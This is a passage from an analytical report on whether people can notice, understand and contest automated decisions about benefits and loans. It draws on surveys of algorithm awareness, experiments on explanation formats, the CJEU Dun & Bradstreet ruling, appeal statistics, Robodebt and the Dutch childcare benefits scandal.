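The British survey covered eight uses of AI, but not hiring. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that regularly commissions surveys on algorithms, found in 2022 that the best-known uses were personalised advertising (69%), facial recognition in public places (67%) and spell-checking (66%). Credit scoring and the preselection of job applicants were not in the top three. About 60% of respondents said they had at least a rough understanding of algorithms, but only 29% thought algorithms had a strong effect on their own lives, barely more than in 2018 (27%). People can therefore know what an algorithm is without suspecting that one was involved in rejecting their job application.

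### Age, schooling and the word "algorithm"

*Kjennskap til algoritmer* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) reports how much members of a Norwegian web panel said they knew about the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and other content online. The survey covered 1,558 people in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018. The table gives the share of each group who said they had no awareness of this use.

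| Group | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| School education only | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Shorter higher education | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Longer higher education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

Digital skills vary with age and schooling in the same way, so they might explain this pattern. But the survey didn't measure digital skills, and age or schooling could affect awareness in other ways.

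The answers are also self-reported. Gran and colleagues warn that some respondents, men perhaps more than women, may have boasted. Others may have underreported their awareness, because the question named algorithms, and a person can know that a website picks things for her without knowing the word. Among Germans with a lower-level secondary education, 54% had heard of the term "algorithm" and 75% of "artificial intelligence". Surveys that ask about algorithms by name therefore probably understate the awareness of people with little schooling.

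It is unclear whether the education gap is closing. In Norway, the gap in "no awareness" between the least and most educated shrank from 28 percentage points to 22. In Germany, the share of people who knew little or nothing about the term "algorithm" fell between 2018 and 2022 from 31% to 17% among the highly educated, but only from 75% to 68% among the least educated. That gap grew from 44 points to 51.

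### Surveys that measured skills

Cotter and Reisdorf used a January 2017 survey of 2,018 American internet users. Respondents rated how strongly six factors, such as their location, their past searches and advertising fees, influenced the results a search engine showed them. Higher ratings gave them a higher knowledge score. They also rated their own ability to use a search engine.

Among people of the same age, sex, race, income and education, those who rated their ability one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.22 standard deviations higher on knowledge. The figure for education was 0.11. When Cotter and Reisdorf also controlled for how often and for how many purposes people searched, the figure for ability fell to 0.06, while the figure for range of purposes was 0.46. Using search engines for many purposes may teach people how the engines work, with ability adding little.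 Or ability may matter because it leads people to use search engines for more purposes, in which case controlling for use hides its effect.

The knowledge score is flawed because anyone who ticked "strong influence" for all six factors got top marks, whether they knew the answers or habitually ticked the last box. The same habit would have raised the score for range of purposes, which came from similar rating scales.

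Reisdorf and Blank, in *Algorithmic literacy and platform trust*, examined the same question with about 2,000 American internet users. They too found that people who rated their skills more highly knew more about algorithms, according to Petrovčič, Reisdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the role of algorithm awareness and knowledge in digital inequalities*. The two American samples are so similar in size and subject that they may be the same sample, in which case the two findings count as one piece of evidence.

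Petrovčič and colleagues surveyed people in Slovenia face to face in 2022. They used true-or-false statements to test awareness of where algorithms are used and knowledge of how they work. Between 39% and 64% of people answered each awareness statement correctly, compared with between 8% and 52% for each knowledge statement.

They then used path analysis, a method that estimates several links in a proposed chain of causes at once. Among people with equally good internet access, those with internet skills one standard deviation higher were on average 0.37 standard deviations more aware. If both follow a normal curve, somebody more skilled than 84% of users would on average be more aware than about 64% of them, though many skilled people would still be less aware than the typical user. Skills had a direct link of 0.28 with knowledge and an indirect link, through awareness, of about 0.18. The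 indirect figure is the link between skills and awareness (0.37) multiplied by the link between awareness and knowledge (0.48).

The study also examined what people gain from using the internet, such as saving money or finding a better job. Knowledge of algorithms was weakly linked to using the internet for more things (0.12), and this wider use was strongly linked to good outcomes (0.60). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between knowledge and outcomes of only 0.07. Awareness had no reliable direct link with wider use. The outcomes did not include getting a wrong decision reversed.

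The analysis covers the 802 people who had used the internet in the previous three months and leaves out a fifth of the sample. People who are offline can also receive a benefits score, and they are probably the least likely to suspect it.

### Whether skills cause awareness

All these surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether skills or awareness came first. Petrovčič and colleagues reordered the causes in their model and found that the alternatives fitted the data as well, or nearly as well. This is unsurprising, because two things are equally correlated whichever one caused the other.

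Confidence may account for part of the Slovenian link between internet skills and awareness of algorithms. People rated their own skills, and answers of "I do not know" counted as wrong on the awareness test. Someone who guessed at all four statements would score two points on average, while someone who knew just as little but answered "I do not know" each time would score none. If the people confident enough to guess also rate their skills highly, skills and awareness scores will be correlated even among people who know nothing about algorithms.

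Skilled people also differ from others in their circumstances. Ragnedda, Ruiu and Calderón‐Gómez (2024), in *Examining the Interplay of Sociodemographic and Sociotechnical Factors*, surveyed 2,004 English parents who were online. Of the social characteristics they examined, only income clearly distinguished people with different levels of digital skill, but motivation, access and social support were also associated with skill. Any of these might also help a person find out about algorithms. The main Slovenian model doesn't hold age, education or income constant. However, Petrovčič and colleagues found that the link between skills and awareness didn't differ significantly between people with and without a college education, so education probably doesn't fully explain the link.

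Awareness can rise without much change in skills. The share of Norwegians who reported no awareness fell by nearly 18 percentage points in two years, which is very fast for an improvement in digital skills. Gran and colleagues suspect publicity was responsible, since the GDPR and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the sharing of Facebook users' data both came in 2018. In a Swiss survey by the university media research department IKMZ, 51% of internet users had learned about algorithms from traditional mass media. Older people were more likely to have learned this way, despite their weaker digital skills.

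Digital skills probably help people notice algorithms online, because skilled people see more of them in action. Whether these skills also help people notice that a decision about a loan or benefit was automated is much less certain. Cotter and Reisdorf say they don't know whether their findings extend beyond search engines, and *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, a research review by Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), is also about digital platforms. Awareness may not carry over from one platform to the next. In *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?*, Eder and Sehl surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and Britain about personalised news and found that awareness differed between platforms as well as by age, gender and political interest.

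A person who knows that shopping sites profile her might well guess that her bank does too, but these surveys didn't test whether people make that connection. Marta seems more likely to learn about automated decisions from the news. She could read about a faulty benefits system in a newspaper and wonder about her own letter, without learning anything from her phone.

### What a notice can change

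A duty to notify, such as the one in Article 26(11) of the AI Act, could remove the advantage that people with digital skills have in noticing automated decisions. For that to happen, the office would have to send the notice, and Marta would have to read it and understand that it concerned her refusal.

Nobody can measure compliance with the AI Act's duty until it starts in December 2027. The nearest evidence concerns privacy statements, in which websites explain what they do with personal data. The European Commission surveyed 27,524 people ten months after the GDPR took effect. In its report, *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), 22% of internet users said that websites always informed them about the conditions when asking for personal data, and another 34% said this happened rarely or never. These answers are impressions, and someone who clicks past a privacy statement may believe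 she was never informed.

Only 13% of internet users said they read privacy statements in full, while 47% read them in part and 37% not at all. Of those who didn't read them in full, 66% blamed the length and 31% found them unclear or hard to understand. Length puts off skilled readers too. A letter about one's own rent is more interesting than a website's privacy statement, so more people would presumably read it, especially if the sentence about the score came near the top.

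Even if the office sends every notice, skilled people may take in more of them. Suppose that, among people who didn't already know about the system, half of the skilled learn about it from the notice, but only a quarter of the unskilled do. Whether the notice widens or narrows the gap in awareness then depends on how many people in each group already knew.

| | Skilled: before | After | Unskilled: before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
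|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many already knew | 80% | 90% | 40% | 55% | 40 points | 35 points |
| Few already knew | 24% | 62% | 12% | 34% | 12 points | 28 points |

The notice narrows the gap where many skilled people already knew, because most of those left to inform are unskilled, but widens it where few people knew, because the better readers gain more. The second row is closer to the British figure for benefits, since 24% and 12% average 18% if the groups are equally large. The notice would still be worth sending, because nearly three times as many unskilled people would know about the system. If it got through to half of each group, the results would be 62% and 56%, and the gap would shrink to 6 points. These rates are invented, but an office could find the real ones by asking a sample of applicants, a week after the letter, how the office had reached its decision.

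### Knowing that there is a right

People who know that a computer scored them may still not know that this gives them any rights. In the Commission's survey, 41% of respondents had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated, the lowest figure of the six GDPR rights listed. The right to see one's own data was the best known, at 65%.

Surprisingly, 8% of all respondents said they had used the right to have a say in automated decisions, about one in five of those who had heard of it. The question used the example of an algorithm deciding on a loan, so some people may have counted any dispute with a bank. The figures are also seven years old.

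Knowledge of the GDPR as a whole varied with education and internet use. Overall, 36% of people had heard of it and knew what it was, compared with 53% of those who had stayed in education until at least age 20 and 50% of regular online shoppers. The differences between countries were larger, and digital skills can't easily explain how the countries ranked. The share who had at least heard of the GDPR ranged from 44% in France to 90% in Sweden. It was 86% in Poland but only 58% in Estonia, a country known for its online public services.

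People seem to want such rights. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, and 61% said the same of information about how a system had reached a decision about them. British law at the time already gave people a right to contest some automated decisions, so some respondents probably wanted a right they already had.

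## Who can find the error in an explained decision

Suppose that after losing the housing benefit, Marta asks her bank for a €2,000 loan to cover the rent, and the bank refuses. This letter states that a scoring system rejected her and gives an explanation. She now knows about the system but has to work out whether it was wrong. How hard that is depends largely on the kind of error.

### Three errors in one refused loan

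The system may have used a false fact. Marta's file shows a debt that a collection agency took over last year, but the debt belongs to another woman with the same name. Marta can spot this without technical knowledge if she sees the entry, because she knows her own life better than anyone at the bank does.

The bank may instead have the facts right but have misapplied its own rule. Suppose its policy is to ignore debts settled more than two years ago, but the system counted one that Marta settled 30 months ago. She would recognise the debt as hers and might well conclude that the refusal was fair. To object, she would have to know the two-year rule. A debt adviser might know it, but Marta probably wouldn't unless the bank told her.

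In the hardest case, the facts are right and the bank followed its rules, but the model is flawed. It gives everyone who recently changed employers a 12% risk of not repaying, which is above the bank's limit. Among cleaners, who often change employers when a contract moves to another firm, the true risk is 5%. Marta is sure she would repay, but 88 of every 100 people with a 12% risk would repay too. Finding 20 colleagues in the same position who had all repaid their loans would not prove the bank's figure wrong, because this would happen about 8% of the time even if the figure were right (0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08).

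Showing that the figure is wrong requires repayment records for many borrowers. The bank has these, but not for the people it refused. Proving some flaws in how a bank uses a model, such as applying a mortgage model to small loans, requires the same kind of records. AI literacy might lead Marta to suspect such a flaw, but she couldn't prove it without the data.

### What each form of explanation asks of the reader

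The bank could explain its refusal in several ways, and each asks something different of Marta.

| Form | What Marta might receive | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of factors | "Collection account, share of credit in use, time in job", with the most important first | Know the terms and compare weights, perhaps on a bar chart |
| Smallest change | "We would have approved the loan if you had no collection account" | Reason about something that did not happen |
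| Example cases | Three similar applicants and the bank's decision on each | Compare the cases and judge which differences matter |
| Interactive display | A web page where she can change her details and see the new result | Use the page, change one detail at a time and interpret the result |

Lists of factors are already common in lending. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give borrowers specific reasons for a refusal, according to the British Financial Conduct Authority's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*. Such a list exposes a false fact only if it is specific enough. If the bank writes "debt history", Marta may think of the debt she once had and never learn that the bank has recorded someone else's debt as hers.

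What researchers call a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result, in one sentence and without a chart. But there is often more than one such change. If Marta is told "We would have approved the loan if you had no collection account", she can go straight to the error. "We would have approved the loan if you earned €150 more a month" might be equally true, but she would look for extra shifts instead.

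Example cases could reveal a misapplied rule if one of the other applicants had an equally old debt and got the loan. Three cases are far too few to reveal a flawed model, especially if the bank chooses them. An interactive display would let Marta change one detail and see what happens, which she couldn't do with her benefits claim. It is also the form that most clearly requires digital skills, because she has to operate it.

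### Seeing things an explanation does not contain

Understanding an explanation includes knowing what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 adults in the United Kingdom on what an explanation told them and what it omitted. The participants saw predictions of whether a person was at high risk of a chronic disease, from one of two models simple enough to display in full.

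Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the most important factors, a map of how the prediction changed as two of the person's measurements changed, a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the result, and the whole model, as either an equation or a tree diagram. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false. The other statement sounded relevant but could not be judged from the explanation, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

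For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on a person's insulin level, but not whether a higher level raised or lowered the risk. Marta could make the same mistake with a list that put "time in job" first, by assuming that her short time had counted against her.

| Form | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two factors | 85% | about 24% |
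| List of factors | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. With three of the four forms, people recognised what the explanation left open less often than the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. They over-read the explanations most in the two forms they understood best.

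The test itself may have encouraged this. People expect a question to have an answer, and participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of eight questions on average, although it was the right answer to four. But Xuan and colleagues found that, when the explanation was the list of factors or the whole model, people who read too much into it were more confident than people who recognised its limits. Someone who misreads a bank's refusal letter in this way may confidently object to the wrong thing.

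Explanations that give the smallest change that would have altered the decision did surprisingly badly, given that researchers often praise them for their simplicity. Showing people several possible changes may work better. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which seeing more than one improved people's understanding.

They also describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019) on a system for university admissions. Interactive explanations and explanations that revealed the algorithm's inner workings both improved people's understanding of it. People who saw the inner workings didn't *feel* that they understood it better, possibly because there was too much information. Understanding also varied with education, so an interactive page may help people on average while some still struggle to understand the algorithm.

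### Finding planted errors

Catching a model's mistakes is a different skill from understanding the model. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by the FCA, directly tested whether people could catch mistakes. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five loan applicants in turn and to accept or challenge each decision. They warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

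One applicant got the loan and four didn't. Three of the refusals were wrong:

- The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed she didn't have.
- The algorithm considered only debt collection accounts, and ignored an income of £180,000 and a low use of available credit.
- The algorithm left out relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, with the average for past applicants. Another listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and effect. A third combined these factors with the averages and data sources, and a fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of people who judged each refusal correctly.

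| Refusal | All available data | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored relevant information | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Nearly everyone caught the false fact, whichever explanation they saw. This is encouraging for someone in Marta's position, but the experiment made the task easy. The applicant's true profile and the algorithm's data were on the same screen, and the researchers told participants to treat the profile as correct. Marta would have to get the bank's data and compare it with her own memory or papers.

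People were much worse at finding flaws in the model, and more information about how it worked made them even worse. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation cut detection of the single-factor error from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. If so, a printed rule should help people catch the second of Marta's possible errors, the miscounted old debt, but none of the five cases tested that kind of error.

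The figures for flawed models may even be too optimistic, because the flaws were unusually visible. Anyone might wonder why a bank would refuse a person who earns £280,000, but there would be no such clue if a model overstated the risk of cleaners who change employers. The researchers counted a refusal as "wrong" when it didn't match their own simplified prediction of missed payments, so a participant who accepted it wasn't necessarily careless.

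The extra detail made people feel more capable. Among those who saw only the list of available data, 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. That share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other groups, even though they made more mistakes. A bank that chose its explanations by asking customers whether they liked them would probably choose one of the less effective ones.

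### How much schooling and technical knowledge help

In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, each step up a five-level education scale was associated with 0.33 more correct answers on an eight-question test, after adjusting for age, sex, technical background and similar characteristics. That amounts to a difference of 1.3 answers, or about 17 percentage points, between the lowest and highest levels.

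The form of the explanation seems to have mattered more. People's understanding of what the explanation stated differed by 35 points between the map and the whole model. The comparison with the 17 points is rough, because that figure also covers the questions about what the explanation left open. But the six personal characteristics in the analysis together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in people's total scores.

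The results for more specialised skills are mixed. People who had studied or worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 2.74 out of 4 on what the explanations stated, compared with 2.46 for everyone else. People's ratings of their own machine learning knowledge didn't reliably predict their scores, but 79% said they had little or none, which left few knowledgeable people for comparison. Surprisingly, people who did better on a short test of graph reading did slightly worse on what the explanations stated (a correlation of −0.20). This isn't enough to conclude that reading graphs well is a handicap, but it gives little reason to think that teaching the skill would help.

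The sample also included few people likely to struggle. Nearly two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and only four of the 200 hadn't finished high school. People who didn't finish high school score far lower than university graduates on the OECD's reading tests, so education could make a much bigger difference with a real refusal letter than it did in this experiment.

Belton and colleagues reported results only by age and sex. Men and women did about equally well. People aged 18 to 24 did worst of any age group, with 77% of their judgements correct, although young adults are among the most digitally skilled people in Europe. They may have done worse because they knew less about borrowing, not because they lacked digital skills. Everyone in the study could complete an online survey, so the results can't show how people without basic digital skills would do.

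### What people want to know before they object

In these experiments, the researchers chose the explanations. A team led from Delft University of Technology instead asked people what they would want. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, choosing seven each with low, medium and high AI literacy.

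Each participant received an invented letter from their city accusing them of an illegal holiday rental and warning of a fine of up to €21,750. The case came from a system that Amsterdam had designed to help officials decide which reports of illegal rentals to investigate, but had not put into use by January 2024. Participants then saw an information sheet about the system that listed factors that had raised their risk score, such as "Street code +3.87".

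Everyone first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, including which rule they had supposedly broken and what evidence the city had. The list of factors didn't answer that. "Don't give me these numbers," one of them said. A street code can explain a high score, but it can't justify accusing someone of breaking the law. Marta has the same problem if her bank writes that people in her district often fail to repay. That may accurately describe the model, but it includes nothing about her own conduct that she could confirm or deny.

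What else people wanted depended on their AI literacy. People with low AI literacy mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they didn't know how they would use the information. Those with medium AI literacy also asked about the data, and thought of objecting to bias or breaches of privacy. Only people with high AI literacy and experience with questions of fairness wanted to challenge technical choices, such as the factors' weights or how the developers had built the model. Those with high AI literacy but no such experience were more like the medium group.

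Participants at all levels of AI literacy could object to the system itself. They questioned whether the city could lawfully use AI for this purpose, whether the policy behind the decision was appropriate and whether a risk score counted as proof. These objections require no data about other people. If they succeed, they can also help everyone the system has flagged, whereas correcting one false fact helps only one person. Some participants thought such challenges would be more feasible for a group than for an individual.

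Some participants began to question the system only when they imagined that they hadn't rented out their home at all. A person with a licence can send the city a copy, but proving that no tourists stayed is much harder. Participants agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes shouldn't be their responsibility, and some wanted compensation for the time it would take.

With only 21 participants, the pattern by AI literacy is only suggestive. Yurrita and colleagues grouped participants by how they rated their own literacy, then adjusted the group boundaries using the interviews, so the groups aren't fully independent of the answers they are supposed to explain. Although all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, a few said they wouldn't have read the information sheet if the interview hadn't required it, and some thought of objections to the system only after reading it.

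### Whose understanding the law requires

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on how intelligible an explanation must be. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

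No amount of literacy would have let CK find the error in that explanation, because it didn't appear to describe the assessment that led to the refusal. She could see only that a good score was inconsistent with a refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had told her too little, but the authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute reached the CJEU through an administrative court in Vienna.

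An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. With these, she could check whether the company had told her the truth. The list would have contained very many example cases, and few people could have used it without help.

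The CJEU gave priority to intelligibility. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". A complex formula alone isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The explanation is meant to enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the headline of the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

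The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the smallest-change explanation, which people in Xuan and colleagues' experiment understood only 53% of the time. That experiment used single-sentence explanations of medical predictions, so a credit company could probably do better. But it can't assume that customers will understand an explanation just because it is short.

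The explanation must be one that "the data subject", the person whose data the company has used, can understand. The judges didn't mention an average customer or a reading level. On a strict reading, an explanation that a graduate could follow would fail if Marta couldn't follow it. On a looser one, a company could send everyone the same plainly written letter. The strict reading fits the purpose of the right better, since someone who can't understand the reasons can't use them to contest the decision. But the strict reading would be hard to apply, because a bank usually doesn't know how well a customer reads. Testing the letter on people with little schooling would be a practical compromise, though the judgment doesn't require companies to test whether people understand.

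The ruling would help Marta more with some of the three errors than with others. She can check for a false fact by using her general right under Article 15 to see the data the bank holds about her. The judges distinguished that right from the right to an explanation. An account of the principles the bank actually applied should include the two-year rule if that rule affected her score, though she would still have to notice that the bank had broken it.

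The ruling helps Marta least when the model itself is flawed, because the evidence consists of other people's data and perhaps the bank's trade secrets. If the bank claims that this information is protected, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much Marta may see. National law can't require that trade secrets always take priority. Even if she received all the information, she would probably need a statistician to find out that cleaners who change employers repay their loans.

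## Who lodges a challenge and who wins it

Marta has a better chance of winning a dispute over her housing benefit than over her loan, because the benefit decision contains a factual error that she can prove. Even if she has obtained her file and seen that the office counted one employer's wages twice, she still has to ask for the review and win it.

### What a challenge demands

In Britain, for example, someone who disagrees with a benefit decision by the Department for Work and Pensions must first ask it to look at the decision again, and can appeal to an independent tribunal only after receiving a notice of the outcome. According to the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation* (2025), she can then post a paper form, submit the appeal online and follow it by e-mail, or open an account where she can save drafts, upload evidence and track progress. The tribunal may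 hear her in person, by telephone or by video, or decide on the papers alone.

Marta's review has fewer stages, but it makes similar demands on her.

| Demand | What Marta has to do | Is it digital? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the route | Learn that a review exists and who handles it | Only if the information is online |
| Get in | Log in to the office's portal | Yes, unless the office accepts paper or calls |
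| Gather documents | Find payslips and bank statements, or ask a former employer | Partly |
| Write reasons | Explain that two reports describe one payment | The typing is, the argument isn't |
| Meet the deadline | See the letter in time and act within a month | Yes, if notices go only to an online mailbox |
| Wait | Pay the rent without the benefit | No |

Researchers call demands like these administrative burden. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Marta's learning cost is finding out that she can ask for a review and how to do so. Her compliance costs are the forms and payslips, and her psychological cost is the stress and stigma of dealing with an office that suspects her of hiding income. Moynihan and colleagues argue that the size of the burden and how the state and the individual share it are often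 deliberate political choices. For example, the benefits office could telephone the employer about the two wage reports instead of leaving Marta to do it.

Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, describe burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality. Some burdens keep people out of a category they want to be in, such as "disabled", while others keep them in one they want to leave. Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism*, gives the example of a parent whom the authorities have labelled deficient and who must provide documents to shed the label. An applicant with a fraud flag on her file is in a similar position.

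A rough way to think about whether someone will challenge is to compare the expected gain with the cost:

chance of winning × value of winning > cost of challenging

If Marta's benefit is worth €3,000 a year and she thinks she has an even chance of winning, her expected gain from a challenge is €1,500, which easily justifies two unpaid days off work. If the error had cost her €60, she would probably let it stand. Digital skills make a challenge easier, but only the part that involves using the portal. The calculation leaves out the rent she has to pay while she waits. Someone with savings can wait four months for a decision that is likely to be in their favour, while Marta may have to move in with her sister and drop the claim.

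### Why a high success rate is hard to read

People who expect to lose have the least reason to take on the burden of a challenge, so a more burdensome process tends to raise the share of strong cases among those lodged. The success rate can then rise even though the process corrects fewer errors.

Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applications, 60 people appeal and 40 of them win. Assume that the tribunal always gets it right. Two thirds of the appeals succeed, which sounds terrible for the office. But if everyone with a good case appealed, only 40 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. If everyone who stayed at home also had a good case, 980 were wrong. In general, if a share *a* of people appeal and a share *s* of them win, the error rate lies between

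*a* × *s* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *s*)

which here means anywhere from 4% to 98%. Only a check of the refusals that nobody challenged can narrow this range.

Appeal rates and outcomes vary widely in American health insurance. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reported that people with insurance bought through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older people, KFF found that 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance were appealed that year. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

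If every reversal counts as an error, at least 9.6% and at most about 98% of the Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong. Even the lower figure may be too high, because an insurer that reverses a refusal after the doctor sends a missing document didn't necessarily make a mistake the first time. The totals don't show how many refusals came from software, or the income and education of the people who appealed.

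Moderation on large online platforms is more clearly automated, since software removes a great deal of content before anyone looks at it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most platforms to give users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge, and forbids platforms from deciding these complaints by software alone. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but they don't have to publish who complained. Complaining takes much less effort than appealing against a benefit refusal. A person who can post a video can probably find the complaint button, so whether they complain may depend less on their digital skills than on whether they think the post is worth the trouble.

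### Half a million British benefit appeals

The Ministry of Justice's evaluation compared online and paper appeals lodged between January 2019 and November 2022. It covered more than 500,000 cases about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, and 78,000 about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. It found little difference between the two channels and drew no firm conclusion about whether the online service had changed how long cases took or how they ended.

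This is some evidence against the idea that people lose because they use paper. It is much weaker evidence about digital skills, because appellants weren't assigned to a channel at random. A skilled person may prefer paper, and a relative may fill in the online form for someone who lacks the skills.

The evaluation also surveyed appellants, about a quarter of whom did not recall using the digital channel. People with high digital capability, younger people, those with higher incomes and those without a health condition or disability were more likely than average to recall using it to communicate with the courts service. The published summary doesn't separate the role of digital skills from that of age, income and health.

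In interviews, some appellants said they wouldn't have gone ahead without the online service. This fits Thomas and Tomlinson's prediction, in an article on online benefit tribunals, that moving appeals online may widen access for some people while limiting it for others. People whose access was limited are harder to find, because someone who gave up never became an appellant.

The courts service's own monitoring has the same gap. HMCTS (2023), the body that runs the courts and tribunals of England and Wales, found no clear evidence that case outcomes differed by "protected characteristics", the legal term for traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and disability. This finding appears to come from its assessment of the benefits tribunal. Income and education aren't protected characteristics. HMCTS (2024) collects data on protected characteristics from people without a lawyer who apply online,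 and from some who apply on paper. It treats equal outcomes and waiting times across groups as a good sign for access to justice. They can be, but in the invented example at the start, skilled and unskilled people won equally often at the review and still had very unequal chances of a correction.

HMCTS listed the high proportion of "lapsed" appeals as a possible barrier. An appeal lapses when the department changes its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. These claimants got a better decision only after appealing, and people with equally good cases who stopped after the department's first refusal did not get one.

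Most of these appeals didn't concern automated decisions in the sense used here. An official decides a PIP claim, usually after a health assessment. Universal Credit is closer, because a computer calculates each month's payment from the wages that employers report. In 2020, the Court of Appeal heard a case about four single mothers whose employers sometimes paid them early because payday fell near a weekend. The system then counted two months' wages in one month and cut their benefit. The software had followed the department's reading of the rules, and the women understood what had gone wrong. They needed lawyers to persuade the court that the department's refusal to fix the problem was irrational.

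### Robodebt and the missing payslips

The tax records behind Australia's Robodebt notices gave people's income for a whole year, but benefits depended on their income in each fortnight. Unless the person supplied better information, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the period of employment, which was often the whole year.

Dan, an invented recipient, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then spends 13 fortnights unemployed and on benefits. He truthfully declares no income in those 13 fortnights. His annual income is A$26,000, which the system averages to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the system finds an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although Dan owes nothing.

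Dan had to disprove this debt. The welfare agency had the power to ask employers for payroll records and often did so before it automated the process. Under Robodebt it mostly left this to recipients, who had to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. The scheme thus moved a large compliance burden from the state to the individual, the kind of political choice that Moynihan and colleagues describe.

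Digital skills could have helped Dan early in the scheme, when letters directed people to an online account to confirm or correct their income. Someone who could log in and download old bank statements had a better chance of removing the debt. Numeracy would have helped him see the effect of the averaging. But if his employer had gone out of business and his bank no longer had the statements, neither skill would have helped him get the evidence.

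Some recipients did win: from 2017, members of the tribunal that heard first appeals set aside debts that the agency had calculated by averaging. The government didn't appeal these rulings, but it kept averaging. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients with the same problem had little chance of learning about them. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated this way. It later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people, and a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

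Robodebt therefore contained two errors, a false income figure and an unlawful method. A well-organised recipient could correct the figure for herself, but correcting the method for everyone took a court case backed by legal-aid lawyers. A recipient with excellent records might even have made the unlawful method harder to notice, because the agency could cancel her debt without defending how it was calculated.

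### The Dutch parents who could not win

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance to cover part of their childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. For years, if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share, the authority reclaimed the entire year's allowance.

In an invented example, a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the allowance covers 90%. The parent owes the remaining €1,000 but can only prove that she paid €600. A proportionate rule would recalculate the allowance as 90% of the €9,600 she can account for, or €8,640, and reclaim €360. The all-or-nothing rule reclaimed the full €9,000, 25 times as much.

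A parent could challenge such a decision, and the case could go up to the Council of State, the country's highest court for these disputes. Until October 2019, the court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law. It then required the authority to consider whether the amount it reclaimed was proportionate. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised the administrative courts along with the politicians and officials, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

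Before October 2019, digital skills made almost no difference to the chance of winning for a parent who had really failed to pay €400. Even if she uploaded every receipt on time and explained the law correctly, the court would still apply the all-or-nothing rule.

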